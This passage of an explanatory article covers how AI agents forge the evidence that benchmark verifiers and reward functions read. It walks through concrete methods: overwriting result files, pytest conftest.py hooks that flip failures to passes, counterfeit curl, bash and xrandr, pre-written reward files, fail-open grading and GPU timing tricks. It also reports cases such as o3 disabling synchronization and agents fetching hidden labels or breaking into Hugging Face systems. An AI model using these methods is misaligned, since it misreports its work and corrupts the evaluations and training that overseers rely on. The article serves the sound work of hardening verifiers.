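# Success checks that read evidence the agent can write or overwrite

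## What is a success predicate, and when does it read evidence the agent can write?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Given a task such as fixing a bug or training a spam filter, it reads files, writes code, runs programs and looks at the output until it stops or runs out of time. The files, programs and services it works in are its environment. The environment usually sits inside a container, which isolates it from other software on a shared machine. An operator can start a fresh container for each attempt and delete it afterwards.

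After the agent stops, another program, called the verifier (or grader), usually decides whether the agent did the task. The success predicate is the condition the verifier computes, such as "all tests pass" or "accuracy is at least 0.90". The deliverable is what the task asked for, such as a patch, a file or a trained model.

Harbor, a framework for running agents in containers, uses a simple success check. Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a directory with an instruction, an environment definition and a test script. After the attempt, Harbor copies the tests into the environment and runs the script, which must write a reward file to a fixed log directory. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, that file typically holds 1 for success or 0 for failure, though it can also hold several numbers, such as an accuracy of 0.95 and a running time. Harbor reads the file and takes whatever it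 contains as the score. The script may run in the agent's container or in a separate one, which Harbor now marks as the default.

The same score can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a training library that runs the Harbor verifier once after each attempt and passes its score to the trainer as the reward. Prime Intellect's *Overview* likewise describes a single framework that defines and scores tasks for both evaluation and training. A flaw in a verifier can therefore produce wrong scores that mislead people reading an evaluation or, in training, change the model itself.

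### Deliverables, and statements about deliverables

A verifier has to read something the agent wrote. Nobody can grade a patch without opening it, so a rule against reading the agent's files would be useless. The flaw arises when the verifier also accepts evidence from agent-writable state. Evidence here means a statement about the deliverable, such as "tests passed", "0.3 seconds" or "accuracy 0.94". Agent-writable state is everything that the agent, or code it leaves behind, can change before or during grading.

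Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. Few designers would award a pass based on the agent's message alone. A line reading "PASSED" in a log file inside the agent's container looks more official, but it deserves no more trust than the message if the agent could have written it.

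It is harder to notice that an agent can write the evidence when code it left behind does the writing, because the agent may have stopped long before the false result appears. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. The verifier applies the agent's patch in a container, runs the project's tests and accepts their output. A patch can add a nine-line configuration file that the test program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. The verifier must apply the patch because it is the deliverable, but doing so gives the patch control over the test report that the verifier reads as evidence.

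Whether a file is a deliverable or evidence depends on the task. If the task is "count the words in this book and write the number to a file", the number is the deliverable, and the verifier should compare it with its own count. If the task is "train a good classifier", the classifier is the deliverable, and a number in a file is only a claim about it.

This allows a simple definition. Let V be the verifier's verdict and G whether the agent really did the task, each either 1 or 0. **A check is forgeable if the agent can reach V = 1 with G = 0 by writing something V reads as evidence.**

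The last clause matters most, and notation makes it exact. Suppose the verdict depends on a deliverable d and on evidence e, so that V = V(d, e), and let e\*(d) be the evidence that an untouched measurement of d would produce. In a forged pass, V(d, e) = 1 although V(d, e\*(d)) = 0, which means the deliverable passed only because the evidence was false.

The definition also concerns what the agent can do, so a check can be forgeable even if it grades a thousand honest runs correctly. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking whether evaluation scores are sound, uses one label for a task that exposes a path to a false score when a run shows no sign of using it, and another for a run in which the agent attempted or used a forbidden path. An exposed path is a reason to repair the task but not to accuse a particular agent.

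### A worked example

In an invented task, an agent must train a spam classifier to an accuracy of at least 0.90 on 1,000 test messages, half of them spam. The agent's working directory contains a script, `evaluate.py`, that runs the classifier on the test messages, computes the accuracy and writes it to `results.json`. The verifier opens `results.json` and returns 1 if the number there is 0.90 or more.

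In an honest run, the agent trains a classifier that labels 930 messages correctly. The script writes 0.93 and the run passes, as it should. If the classifier had labeled only 840 correctly, the script would have written 0.84 and the run would have failed, which would also have been the right verdict.

Suppose the agent has the 840 classifier and is short of time. It can open `results.json` and replace 0.84 with 0.94. The classifier is no better than before, so G = 0, but V = 1.

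The agent can instead leave the results file alone and edit `evaluate.py` to skip every message on which the classifier's confidence is low. If 700 messages remain and the classifier gets 665 of them right, the script writes 0.95. This is harder to detect because nobody entered a false number. The script calculates 0.95 correctly, but that is no longer the accuracy specified in the task. A verifier that reruns `evaluate.py` would catch an overwritten results file, since the rerun yields 0.84, but would miss the edited script, which yields 0.95 every time.

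The fix is to have the agent submit `predictions.csv`, with one predicted label per test message, instead of the accuracy. The verifier then computes the accuracy with its own code and its own copy of the true labels.

| Run | Correct out of 1,000 | Number in `results.json` | Verifier reads the file | Verifier reruns the agent's `evaluate.py` | Verifier recomputes from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
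| Honest, good classifier | 930 | 0.93 | pass | pass | pass |
| Honest, weaker classifier | 840 | 0.84 | fail | fail | fail |
| Overwrites the results file | 840 | 0.94 | pass | fail | fail |
| Edits the metric code | 840 | 0.95 | pass | pass | fail |

The agent also wrote `predictions.csv` and can put anything in it, but that does little to help it pass. A file of coin flips would get about 500 labels right, and 900 is about 25 standard deviations above that. The verifier still reads a file from the agent, but the file no longer contains a claim about its own quality. This works only if the true labels are out of the agent's reach and the recomputation runs where neither the agent nor its leftover code can interfere.

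The example has a close real counterpart in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark of three machine-learning tasks (credit risk, image classification and sentiment analysis) in which the agent's workspace contains an editable `evaluate.py`. For each run, the benchmark records both the metric that the workspace reports and a reference metric. In the protected settings, the reference metric comes from clean copies of the scoring code kept outside the workspace.

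A gap between the two numbers does not by itself prove tampering. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the numbers still differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with another. Atinafu and Cohen label such cases inconclusive. They call a run tampered with only if there is also direct evidence, such as a changed fingerprint of the evaluation script.

### Leaked answers and weak tests

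Two other flaws also lead to an undeserved pass. People often call all of them "reward hacking", the general name for getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, but it is useful to distinguish them because they need different repairs.

One is the leaked answer. The true labels for the 1,000 messages are in a folder the agent can read, and the agent copies them into `predictions.csv` instead of building a classifier. The agent hasn't forged any evidence, and the recomputing verifier correctly finds an accuracy of 1.00.

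Zheng and colleagues describe a run of this kind in Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent had to identify which telecom customer records referred to the same customer. It found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them to the required output format. A properly isolated verifier gave the run full marks. Another run on the same task worked out the groupings from the visible records and received the same score. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had broken into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in search of benchmark solutions. This incident also belongs under leaked answers.

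The other flaw is a weak test, where the evidence is true and the agent has read nothing it shouldn't, but the success predicate requires too little. If 920 of the 1,000 messages were legitimate, a program that labels everything "not spam" would have a true score of 0.92 without catching any spam. In the notation above, V(d, e\*(d)) is already 1, so the agent doesn't need to forge evidence.

Atinafu and Cohen provide the best evidence on whether two of these three problems, forged evidence and leaked answers, are really separate. They ran scripted attacks of both kinds under four sets of rules, with 120 runs per setting for each of two models. With no protection, both attacks succeeded every time. When clean external code did the scoring, tampering with the evaluator never worked, but reading the held-out data still worked in every run. When access to the held-out data was blocked instead,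 reading it never worked, but tampering did in every run. Only the two defences together stopped both attacks. These results strongly suggest that the two problems are separate. Because the attacks were scripted, the figures measure how well the defences work, not how often a model would try to attack.

The published taxonomies make much the same distinctions under different names. Wang and colleagues list "isolation failure" and "trusting untrusted output" separately from "answers shipped with the test", with further classes for weak matching and gaps in evaluation logic. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forged observations and tampering with the checks from disclosure of the answers, and leaves weak acceptance conditions to the task's author. Zheng and colleagues point out that hidden tests may stay secret while the verifier is writable. Hiding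 the answers therefore does not stop the agent from writing to `results.json`.

### Tampering with a reward function and tampering with its inputs

The theory behind this predates current agents. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when a reward-maximising agent gains from interfering with the process that computes its reward. In simplified notation, the agent receives a reward r = R(o; θ), where R is the implemented reward function, θ is its settings, and o is what the function observes. The observation o = O(s; φ) depends on the state of the world s and the measuring arrangement φ. They distinguished two kinds of interference. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes θ, and with the function's inputs if it pushes φ outside its intended range.

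The running example is a small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the grid contains tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both to +1 and collects everything. In another version, stepping on a tile adds a fake diamond to the view that the reward function shares with the agent. The agent then gets the most reward by filling the view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

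In the spam classifier example, overwriting `results.json` is input tampering, because the rule "0.90 or more" is intact but the number it receives no longer comes from measuring the classifier. Editing `evaluate.py` is tampering with the reward function if the metric code counts as part of that function. If only the threshold rule counts, `evaluate.py` is a measuring instrument and editing it is also input tampering. Everitt and colleagues accept that their definition depends on which part of the environment one chooses to interpret as the reward function. The choice matters little to someone designing a verifier, since the agent must be unable to change either the metric code or the results file.

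Their framework also supports using "can" in the definition of a forgeable check. They draw diagrams of cause and effect and look for a path from the agent's action, through the reward function or its inputs, to the reward. If no such path exists, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering, but if one does, the agent may have something to gain, and the diagram alone cannot show whether it does.

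One way to keep an agent from tampering with its reward is to isolate the reward process. Everitt and colleagues did not expect isolation to work indefinitely as agents became more capable, and they preferred to change what the agent optimises. Under their assumptions, for example, an agent that judges its future plans by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function for later. They were thinking mostly about future agents, and judged that those of the day largely lacked the ability to tamper seriously. By 2026, Houlamy and colleagues had listed the parts of grading that agents can reach in many benchmarks (the tests, the tools the tests run, the files they read and the reports they produce) and reported that agents had already used every one.

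## How does a forged result travel from the agent's files to its score?

Several programs turn the patch an agent submits into a score on a leaderboard, and each reads something that an earlier one wrote. A typical coding benchmark starts with the patch and adds the test fixtures, which are the data and set-up code that a test loads before it runs. A test runner executes the tests and prints the outcomes to a log. A parser extracts the outcomes from the log, and a script turns them into a score and writes it to the reward file. The score collector, which belongs to the evaluation system rather than to the task, reads the file and stores the score.

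A forged result can enter at almost any of these links. Later programs then handle it just like a genuine one, so nothing crashes and no warning appears. The table shows how far along this chain an agent can reach when it has administrator rights and the grading later runs in the same container, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Link | Who can change it | What the next link relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | The agent, by design | Opening or running it changes nothing else |
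| Test fixtures | The agent beforehand, or its code while the tests run | The fixtures still pose the designers' problem |
| Test runner | The agent, through configuration files, replaced programs or code that the tests import | Each recorded outcome is the real one |
| Log | Any code that can print during the tests | A line reading "PASSED" comes from a test that passed |
| Parser | The agent, if the parser's file is in the container; otherwise the agent controls only its input | The list of results is complete and true |
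| Reward file | Any process that can write to the log directory | The verifier wrote it, after grading |
| Score collector | Normally only the operator, because it runs outside the container | The score measures the deliverable |

Other arrangements limit the agent's ability to affect its score but don't remove it. Houlamy and colleagues compared where several evaluation frameworks run these steps. The SWE-bench harness uses a fresh container, but the patched code runs there while the log is being written. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps its scoring code outside the sandbox, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically runs it in the sandbox where the agent worked. The Task Standard of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs the scoring code in the agent's container under a different user account. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming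 tasks, grades in a separate container but first applies the agent's patch, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run. In each case the designers wrote the scoring code, but the agent's work can interfere with the measurements it uses.

### A correct test with a false report

The nine-line file that forges SWE-bench passes is called `conftest.py`, and it works through the test runner, pytest, a standard program for testing Python code. Developers use `conftest.py` files to register hooks, functions that pytest calls at fixed moments. Just after a test finishes, pytest creates a record of whether it passed, and a hook called at that moment can edit the record.

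If the agent's patch has not fixed the bug, the test calls the broken function, compares the wrong value with the right one and raises an error. Pytest catches the error and correctly records a failure. The hook then changes the record to "passed" and deletes the explanation of the failure, so pytest prints a line that begins with PASSED and names the test.

This is possible because the test and the agent's files share one Python process, as Wang and colleagues point out. A test must load the code it examines, and code loaded into a process can usually change anything else in that process. The SWE-bench harness has a partial defence. According to Houlamy and colleagues, its code includes a note that a patch can print passing lines, and the harness catches them if the test command also exits with an error. The hook avoids this because pytest determines its exit status from the same edited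 records.

The parser added little protection. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the parser read the part of the log between two marker lines and counted any line that began with PASSED and a test's name. The markers were ordinary text that the agent's code could also print. If the parser found no results between them, it searched the entire log.

The final comparison is also easy to satisfy. The rule is explicit in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark of longer software tasks. A run succeeds if R ⊆ P, where R is the set of tests that a correct patch must pass and P is the set that the parser lists as passed. Extra names in P don't affect the result, so a forger who does not know R can claim a pass for every test name in the project. In the attack on SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks, a `conftest.py` file replaced the parser, which was stored in the container, with one that listed every test as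 passed.

Wang and colleagues wrote the SWE-bench file themselves, while an auditing agent built their attacks on SWE-bench Pro and the other benchmarks. They showed that a forged result can reach the score by these routes, but not that models use them in ordinary runs.

### Why restoring the test files is not enough

SWE-bench's designers anticipated that an agent might edit the tests. Before grading, the harness restores every file named in the reference test patch to its original state. This precaution is useful even when agents are not trying to cheat. Houlamy and colleagues had agents attempt Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tasks in the ordinary way, then compared the original graders with their own, which always uses the original tests. The graders gave different results in 18 of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of those 18, the agent had changed test files to fit its own code or had added tests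 that did not compile, and the original grader ran the files as the agent had left them.

The trouble is that restoration works from a list of known files. A new `conftest.py` is not on the list, so it stays.

A longer blocklist does not solve this. Wang and colleagues repaired the harness so that it rejected any patch touching `conftest.py` or several other files that load automatically. Their auditing agent got around the repair by adding an ordinary-looking module to the project's own package and a line to the package's start-up file to import it. The module ran as soon as the tests imported the package. It worked out the names of the tests, wrote a passing line for each one to the log and ended the process before any real test started. The repaired harness accepted this on 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. It is hard to see which file name could have been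 added to the blocklist to prevent this, since the agent has to edit the package to do its task.

Moving the tests to a clean container doesn't prevent forgery if test files the agent can alter are copied there too. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the agent must fix a calculation in Astropy, a library for astronomers. They moved grading to a fresh container but copied the whole project folder across, including test files the agent could alter, which replaced the genuine ones. They then copied only the file containing the fix and supplied the tests separately.

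The next attack left the test files unchanged. The tests checked their results with a comparison function from NumPy, a numerical library, and the attack replaced that function with one that does nothing. The tests then finished without an error, as pytest recorded, because nothing had compared their results with the expected values. An unchanged test file therefore guarantees little if the agent's code can change the functions that the file calls.

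Agents can also tamper with fixtures, and this can be hard to see. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must write a program that plans how a two-legged robot walks, jumps and runs. The verifier simulates the robot and checks that the planned movements obey its physics. The description of the robot, including its masses and joints, is a fixture. One agent submitted a planner with a function that rewrites this description, setting the mass of most body parts to 10⁻¹² and removing the damping from the joints. This makes the robot nearly weightless, so almost any movement is physically acceptable.

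The agent wrote only its planner and a scratch file, both of which it was allowed to write. The robot's file would change later, when the verifier ran the planner, so a file-access log would list the verifier as the program that changed it. Zheng and colleagues attributed the tampering to the agent only by reading the submitted code and its editing history. Restoring the fixture after the agent stops would not prevent the tampering, because the planner runs after the restoration.

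### A reward file that exists before grading

At a later step, an agent can ignore the tests and write the score itself. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 programming tasks that allow up to 20 hours each, runs the agent and then the verifier in the same sandbox. Its grading script ends by calling a scoring program that writes the reward file, which Harbor later reads. Wang and colleagues found that the agent could create that file in advance with the maximum score in it.

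If the grading script runs to the end, it overwrites the forged score with the real one. If the script stops early, perhaps because an expected file is missing, the forged score remains and Harbor collects it. Forging the score in advance therefore works only if the script stops early, but an agent that can delete a file the script needs can make that more likely.

Deleting any existing reward file at the start of the grading script doesn't remove a forged score if the script stops before the deletion runs. Wang and colleagues put the deletion in a clean-up script that each task's grading script would load. On several tasks, the grading script stopped before loading the clean-up, so the forged score survived again. Their test exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the tasks' real container images were unavailable and the scripts stopped when files were missing from the substitutes.

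A forged result can survive even when the verifier writes last. In SkillsBench, a benchmark of coding skills, the same researchers' attack installed a start-up file that Python loads automatically. Whenever a Python program tried to overwrite the forged reward file, the added code sent the new score to a decoy file instead, so the verifier's write appeared to succeed while the forged file stayed unchanged.

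### Tools that the tests call by name

Test scripts depend on programs that people don't usually think of as part of the test, such as a shell, a package installer, a download utility or a clock. Terminal-Bench copies its tests into the container only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot have edited them. But the script that runs the tests calls programs that were already in the container.

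In particular, the script used the download utility `curl` to fetch the installer for uv, a tool that installs and runs Python programs, and then used uv to launch pytest. In the attack that Wang and colleagues report, the agent replaces `curl` with a program that behaves normally except when someone requests that installer. The events after that are:

1. The test script requests the installer, and the false `curl` supplies a counterfeit.
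2. The counterfeit installer puts a modified launcher in place of the real one.
3. The script asks the launcher to run pytest. The launcher writes a 1 to the reward file, prints invented test results and exits without an error.

The genuine tests stay in the container, but nothing reads them. Comparing them with the originals would show no difference, and the log would look like that of a successful run.

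After this attack, Wang and colleagues changed the harness so that it printed a long random string before and after the test output, and the parser read only the text in between. The agent could not predict the string, so it could not print a false section of its own. The next attack replaced the shell, `bash`, with a wrapper that let the harness print both random strings but responded to the test command by printing a passing result between them. The strings correctly showed that the text came from the harness's own test command, but the agent had supplied the program that executed that command.

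### When the deliverable is the state of a machine

In the spam classifier example, the verifier could avoid relying on the agent's claims by recomputing the accuracy from the predictions. This is harder when the task is to configure a computer, because the verifier usually checks the configuration by querying programs on that same computer.

Task 1219 in SETA, an automatically generated collection of command-line tasks, is a good example. A server has to run browser tests that take screenshots at three sizes, and since it has no monitor, the agent must install and configure a dummy display. A display utility called `xrandr` should then list all three resolutions. Zeng and colleagues told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the task and did not show them the verifier's code. The agents found three separate ways:

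- **False packages.** They built installation packages with the names of the required driver and utilities but no working software inside. The package manager then listed the software as installed.
- **A false process.** They started a dummy program under the name and arguments of the real display server, and created the files that made its start-up script appear to have succeeded.
- **A false utility.** They replaced `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

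In the first case, the package manager correctly lists a package with the right name, but the verifier wrongly treats that as proof of a working driver. In the third case, the utility itself is fake. Fixing one of these routes can easily leave the others open. For example, a verifier might look inside the packages but still take the resolutions from whatever program is called `xrandr`.

File permissions also protect less than usual here, because the task is to install a driver, which normally requires administrator rights. A better check might take a screenshot at each size and measure the image, which is closer to what the server is for, though the image would still come from a machine the agent had configured.

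In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, Wang and colleagues found about 300 tasks, out of 369, where the grader checked files or settings from the agent's virtual machine. An agent could pass these tasks without doing the underlying work by putting the minimum that the grader checked for in the right place.

### What one test leaves behind for the next

In each attack above, the agent must first prepare the container or submit code that interferes with the runner. A verifier can also make an attack possible by running two tests in the same place.

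Terminal-Bench's `polyglot-c-py` task asks for a program that works both as Python and as C. The tests run the Python side, then the compiled C side, in the same environment. During the first test, the Python side can replace the compiled C program with another that prints the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues noticed this when they converted the task to their own grading system. They report that a submission whose C side prints nothing passes the original grader.

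Both tests compare output with the right answer, and each would give the correct verdict if run alone. But the second test checks a different program from the one the agent's C code produced, so its result doesn't measure that code. Inspecting the container when the agent stopped would not have revealed this, because the swap happens between the two tests. Besides files, running processes and cached results can also carry changes from one test to the next.

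### When missing evidence counts as a pass

An agent can sometimes pass by preventing any evidence from appearing. A verifier is fail-open if it treats a crash, a missing result or a skipped test as a pass. In the earlier notation, with ∅ for missing evidence, a fail-open verifier returns V(d, ∅) = 1 for some deliverable d that it would reject after a proper measurement, where V(d, e\*(d)) = 0.

Terminal-Bench's harness passed a run if every result the parser found was a pass. An empty list also meets that condition, so a run that produced no results counted as a success. The R ⊆ P rule in SWE-bench Pro starts from the required tests instead of the results received, so an empty P fails as long as R contains at least one test.

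Wang and colleagues found other versions of this flaw. In MLE-bench, which sets agents machine-learning competitions, the grader caught any error during scoring and returned an empty score, which later steps did not count as a failure. A submission with the right format but impossible values could trigger this. In about 13 SkillsBench tasks, the tests skipped themselves when the agent's output was missing. The researchers changed those skips to failures.

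Fail-open grading can also raise an honest agent's score by accident. In five of the 18 disagreements in Houlamy and colleagues' comparison of graders, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed. All five came from a single DeepSWE task, which the agents had been attempting normally.

Moving the grader to another container does not fix fail-open exposure. Zheng and colleagues examined six isolation measures and found that none removed any of it. This exposure depends on how the verifier interprets a result and has little to do with who can reach it.

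### How the links combine

A weakness at one link often becomes useful only because of another further along, as in the complete attack on FrontierSWE. The forged reward file was enough when grading crashed, but Wang and colleagues wanted an attack that also worked when grading finished. Their auditing agent therefore placed a false `python3` command where the system would find it before the real one. When the grading script called the scoring program, the false command detected the call, wrote the maximum score again and exited normally. Some tasks used uv to launch Python if it was available, so the attack renamed uv to make those tasks fall back on the false `python3`.

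Zheng and colleagues counted such combinations in agent runs that people had reviewed and labelled. They divided the cheating into 419 episodes, each following one causal route from a first weakness to an outcome. About a quarter of these routes (110) began at one weakness and ended at another, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses were of different kinds.

The most common transitions were these:

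| Where the route began | Where it ended | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controlled something that belonged to the grading | A score from a source the agent could influence | 24 |
| The agent controlled something that belonged to the grading | A fail-open result | 21 |
| Material reached the grading outside the declared deliverable | A fail-open result | 13 |

The replaced download utility in Terminal-Bench fits the first row. The agent controls a program that the grading depends on, and Harbor ultimately takes its score from a file written by the agent's launcher. An agent that broke the test runner so that the parser found nothing would fit the second row.

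The direction of these routes is fairly consistent. Weaknesses that let the agent see hidden information began 69 chains and ended only four, while untrusted score sources and fail-open handling together began five and ended 77. The runs mix cheating that people had asked for with cheating that was unprompted, and the tasks are not a random sample, so these figures are weak evidence of how often this happens. They are better evidence of where to look for the damage. A reviewer who inspects only the reward file will often see just the end of a route that began in a tool, a configuration file or a fixture.

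Closing the last link is usually the easier repair, for instance by deleting old reward files and treating an empty result as a failure. This was not enough on FrontierSWE, where the clean-up script also searched for a genuine Python interpreter and accepted a backup copy that the agent had left under a plausible name. The agent's control over the tools therefore let the attack succeed despite the repair. Closing only the first link is also not enough, because a fail-open verifier will still pass any run that crashes, even by accident, as in DeepSWE.

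## How can an agent falsify a timing measurement?

On some tasks, such as making a program run faster, the score depends on a duration that the test script measures by calling a clock. The verifier can't determine this duration by inspecting the deliverable, so it has to run the submitted code and time it. The code can interfere with the timing while it runs.

Most documented cases involve GPU kernels. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it, for example to multiply two matrices. Such operations take up most of an AI model's computing time, so faster kernels save money. In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, the agent is given an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster kernel that computes the same result.

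### How a verifier measures speed

The verifier runs the PyTorch reference and the submission on the same input and checks that their outputs agree within a tolerance. It times both and divides:

speedup = reference time / submission time

A GPU works separately from the computer's main processor. When a Python program calls a kernel, the processor queues the job and moves on to the next line of code, often long before the GPU has finished. The verifier must therefore call a synchronization function, which waits for the GPU to finish, before reading the clock.

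Suppose the reference takes 6 milliseconds (ms) from the call to the end of the work, the submission takes 5 ms, and putting either job in the queue takes 0.02 ms.

| Verifier waits for | Reference time | Submission time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 ms | 5 ms | 1.2 |
| The reference only | 6 ms | 0.02 ms | 300 |
| Neither | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 1.0 |

A missing wait helps the agent only if the reference program is still timed correctly, for instance because the verifier timed it before loading the submission. If the wait is missing for both programs, the errors cancel out.

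Very short jobs are hard to compare by timing, even when nobody interferes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes dozens of tasks that ran in microseconds, where the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could obscure any difference between a good kernel and a poor one. The benchmark's developers enlarged the inputs so that tasks would take between 1 and 15 ms. The time for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

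### Switching off the wait

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described a submission by OpenAI's model o3 that combined several tricks. The task was to write a fast kernel in Triton, a GPU programming language, to compute running totals. The scoring program calculated the correct answer, called and timed o3's function, and compared the two results.

The submitted code worked as follows:

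1. When the scoring program loaded the code, it disabled the synchronization function. The scorer's later calls to that function returned at once, without waiting.
2. When the scorer called the kernel, the code searched back through the call stack, the chain of functions still waiting for a result. One of them held the answer that the scorer had already calculated.
3. If the code found that answer, it returned it and did no GPU work.
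4. If it found nothing, it restored synchronization, ran a real kernel and waited once. It then disabled synchronization again, so that any further wait by the scorer would be skipped.

The result was correct and appeared to take almost no time. Returning the scorer's answer would probably have been enough to produce a very short measured time, since it left no GPU work to wait for. o3 made its changes in the memory of the running process and didn't need to edit the scoring script on disk, so comparing the script with a clean copy would not have revealed them.

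In another of METR's examples, o3 faked the correctness check instead of the timing. Its code returned an object with the right shape and data type that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with. The object needed only one element of GPU memory, and o3's notes gave the running time as about 0 ms. That time was genuine because the code did almost nothing, but the result showing that the outputs matched was false. A speed score depends on both a duration and a correctness check, so forging either one can be enough to falsify the score.

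Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA built *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark of 235 kernel problems. They ran an optimizing agent on it to obtain fast kernels as baselines, and flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking, or attempts to game the evaluation. They used what they had seen to design the protections in their harness. Because the agent's job was to produce fast kernels, this figure is better evidence about ordinary optimization than attacks by agents told to cheat, though it describes only one agent on one benchmark.

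### Doing the work outside the timed interval

A submission can hide its work from the timer without changing the clock or the wait, often by using streams. A stream is a queue of GPU jobs that run in order, but different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench originally timed a kernel by placing one marker in the main stream before the call and another after it, then measuring the time between them. If the submission sends its real work to a second stream, the main stream has nothing to run between the markers, so the GPU passes the second almost immediately after the first.

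KernelBench waited for the whole GPU to finish, but only after the end marker had fixed the duration. The output could therefore be complete and correct by the time anyone checked it.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels, with measured speed as the reward. Of the 250 implementations it produced, 82 ran work on extra streams that the timer did not wait for, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. Waiting for every stream to finish before recording the end time fixes this.

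A submission can also postpone the work. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, describes submissions that return a wrapper object instead of a finished result. The wrapper does the calculation only when the verifier reads the values, after the clock has stopped. To prevent this, the benchmark requires real, fully computed outputs before it accepts a timing.

In both cases, protecting the timing functions from changes would not help, because the clock can work correctly while the interval it measures no longer contains the calculation.

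### Cached and borrowed results

Verifiers usually run a kernel many times and average the results, because single timings are noisy. If every run uses the same input, a submission can calculate the answer once and return a stored copy in later runs. The code in *CUDA-L1* recognised repeated inputs by their address in memory. Many verifiers also make a few warm-up runs before they start timing, so even the one real calculation can go untimed.

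Other submissions never calculate the answer. After the reference implementation finishes, the system may free the memory that held the output. A submission that then allocates a block of the same size can receive that memory, with the correct values still in it, and return it unchanged. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this method among the common ways to cheat KernelBench.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives a simple fix: keep the reference output in memory until the check is over, so that the submission cannot receive the same block of memory. Otherwise, even a faulty kernel that fails to write some of its outputs might pass by accident, because the right numbers were already there.

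The same system inspects the source code of submissions and rejects those that patch timing functions or evaluation code. This inspection takes few resources, but like the blocklist for SWE-bench patches, it catches only the forms of tampering its designers thought of.

### Speedups that were too good to be true

The best-known false result came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch, but outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. According to an update to Hackster's article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the program that graded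 the kernels, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The false speed results came from a failed correctness check, as with o3's object that equalled everything.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI later examined how much of such results came from the benchmark. Their new optimization system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49x after they removed the tasks they considered flawed. Some kernels had reached false speedups of 50x to 120x.

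Most of this had nothing to do with the clock. In one task, the agent had to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero off its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference did a full matrix multiplication, although it is enough to multiply each row of the other matrix by one number. A kernel that did only the row scaling was 51 times faster. The kernel was correct and its timing may well have been accurate, but most of the speedup came from the reference's unnecessary work. In the earlier notation, V(d, e\*(d)) was already 1, so this is a weak test rather than a forgery.

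Other tasks had outputs so close to zero, or so similar from one input to the next, that a kernel could pass without doing the calculation properly. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired many of these tasks but kept some that METR had filtered out, reasoning that real models contain similar operations. People can reasonably disagree about when removing redundant work is a good optimization and when it exploits the task.

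Lange and colleagues built a replacement called robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several input settings and starting states, estimates the running time in more than one way, and uses NVIDIA's profiling tools to examine what the GPU did. Language models screen the kernels before the hardware tests, which can save computing time. They were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, so the hardware tests are still needed.

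Arithmetic alone can catch some false timings. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The calculation needs about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations, which take at least 0.138 ms at the chip's peak rate of about 990 trillion per second. Moving the matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.029 ms, but this can overlap with the calculation, so any measured time below 0.138 ms must be wrong.

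This check doesn't depend on anything the agent can write, and it would expose a kernel that seemed to take no time. It would miss a smaller forgery, such as a reported time of 0.2 ms for a kernel that really takes 0.4 ms, because 0.2 ms is still physically possible. Lin and colleagues build hardware limits into the score, where 0.5 means matching a baseline and 1.0 means reaching the limit. That makes an implausible result easy to see, but their harness also runs submissions in a separate process and inspects the submitted code.

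### Protecting a timer used for training

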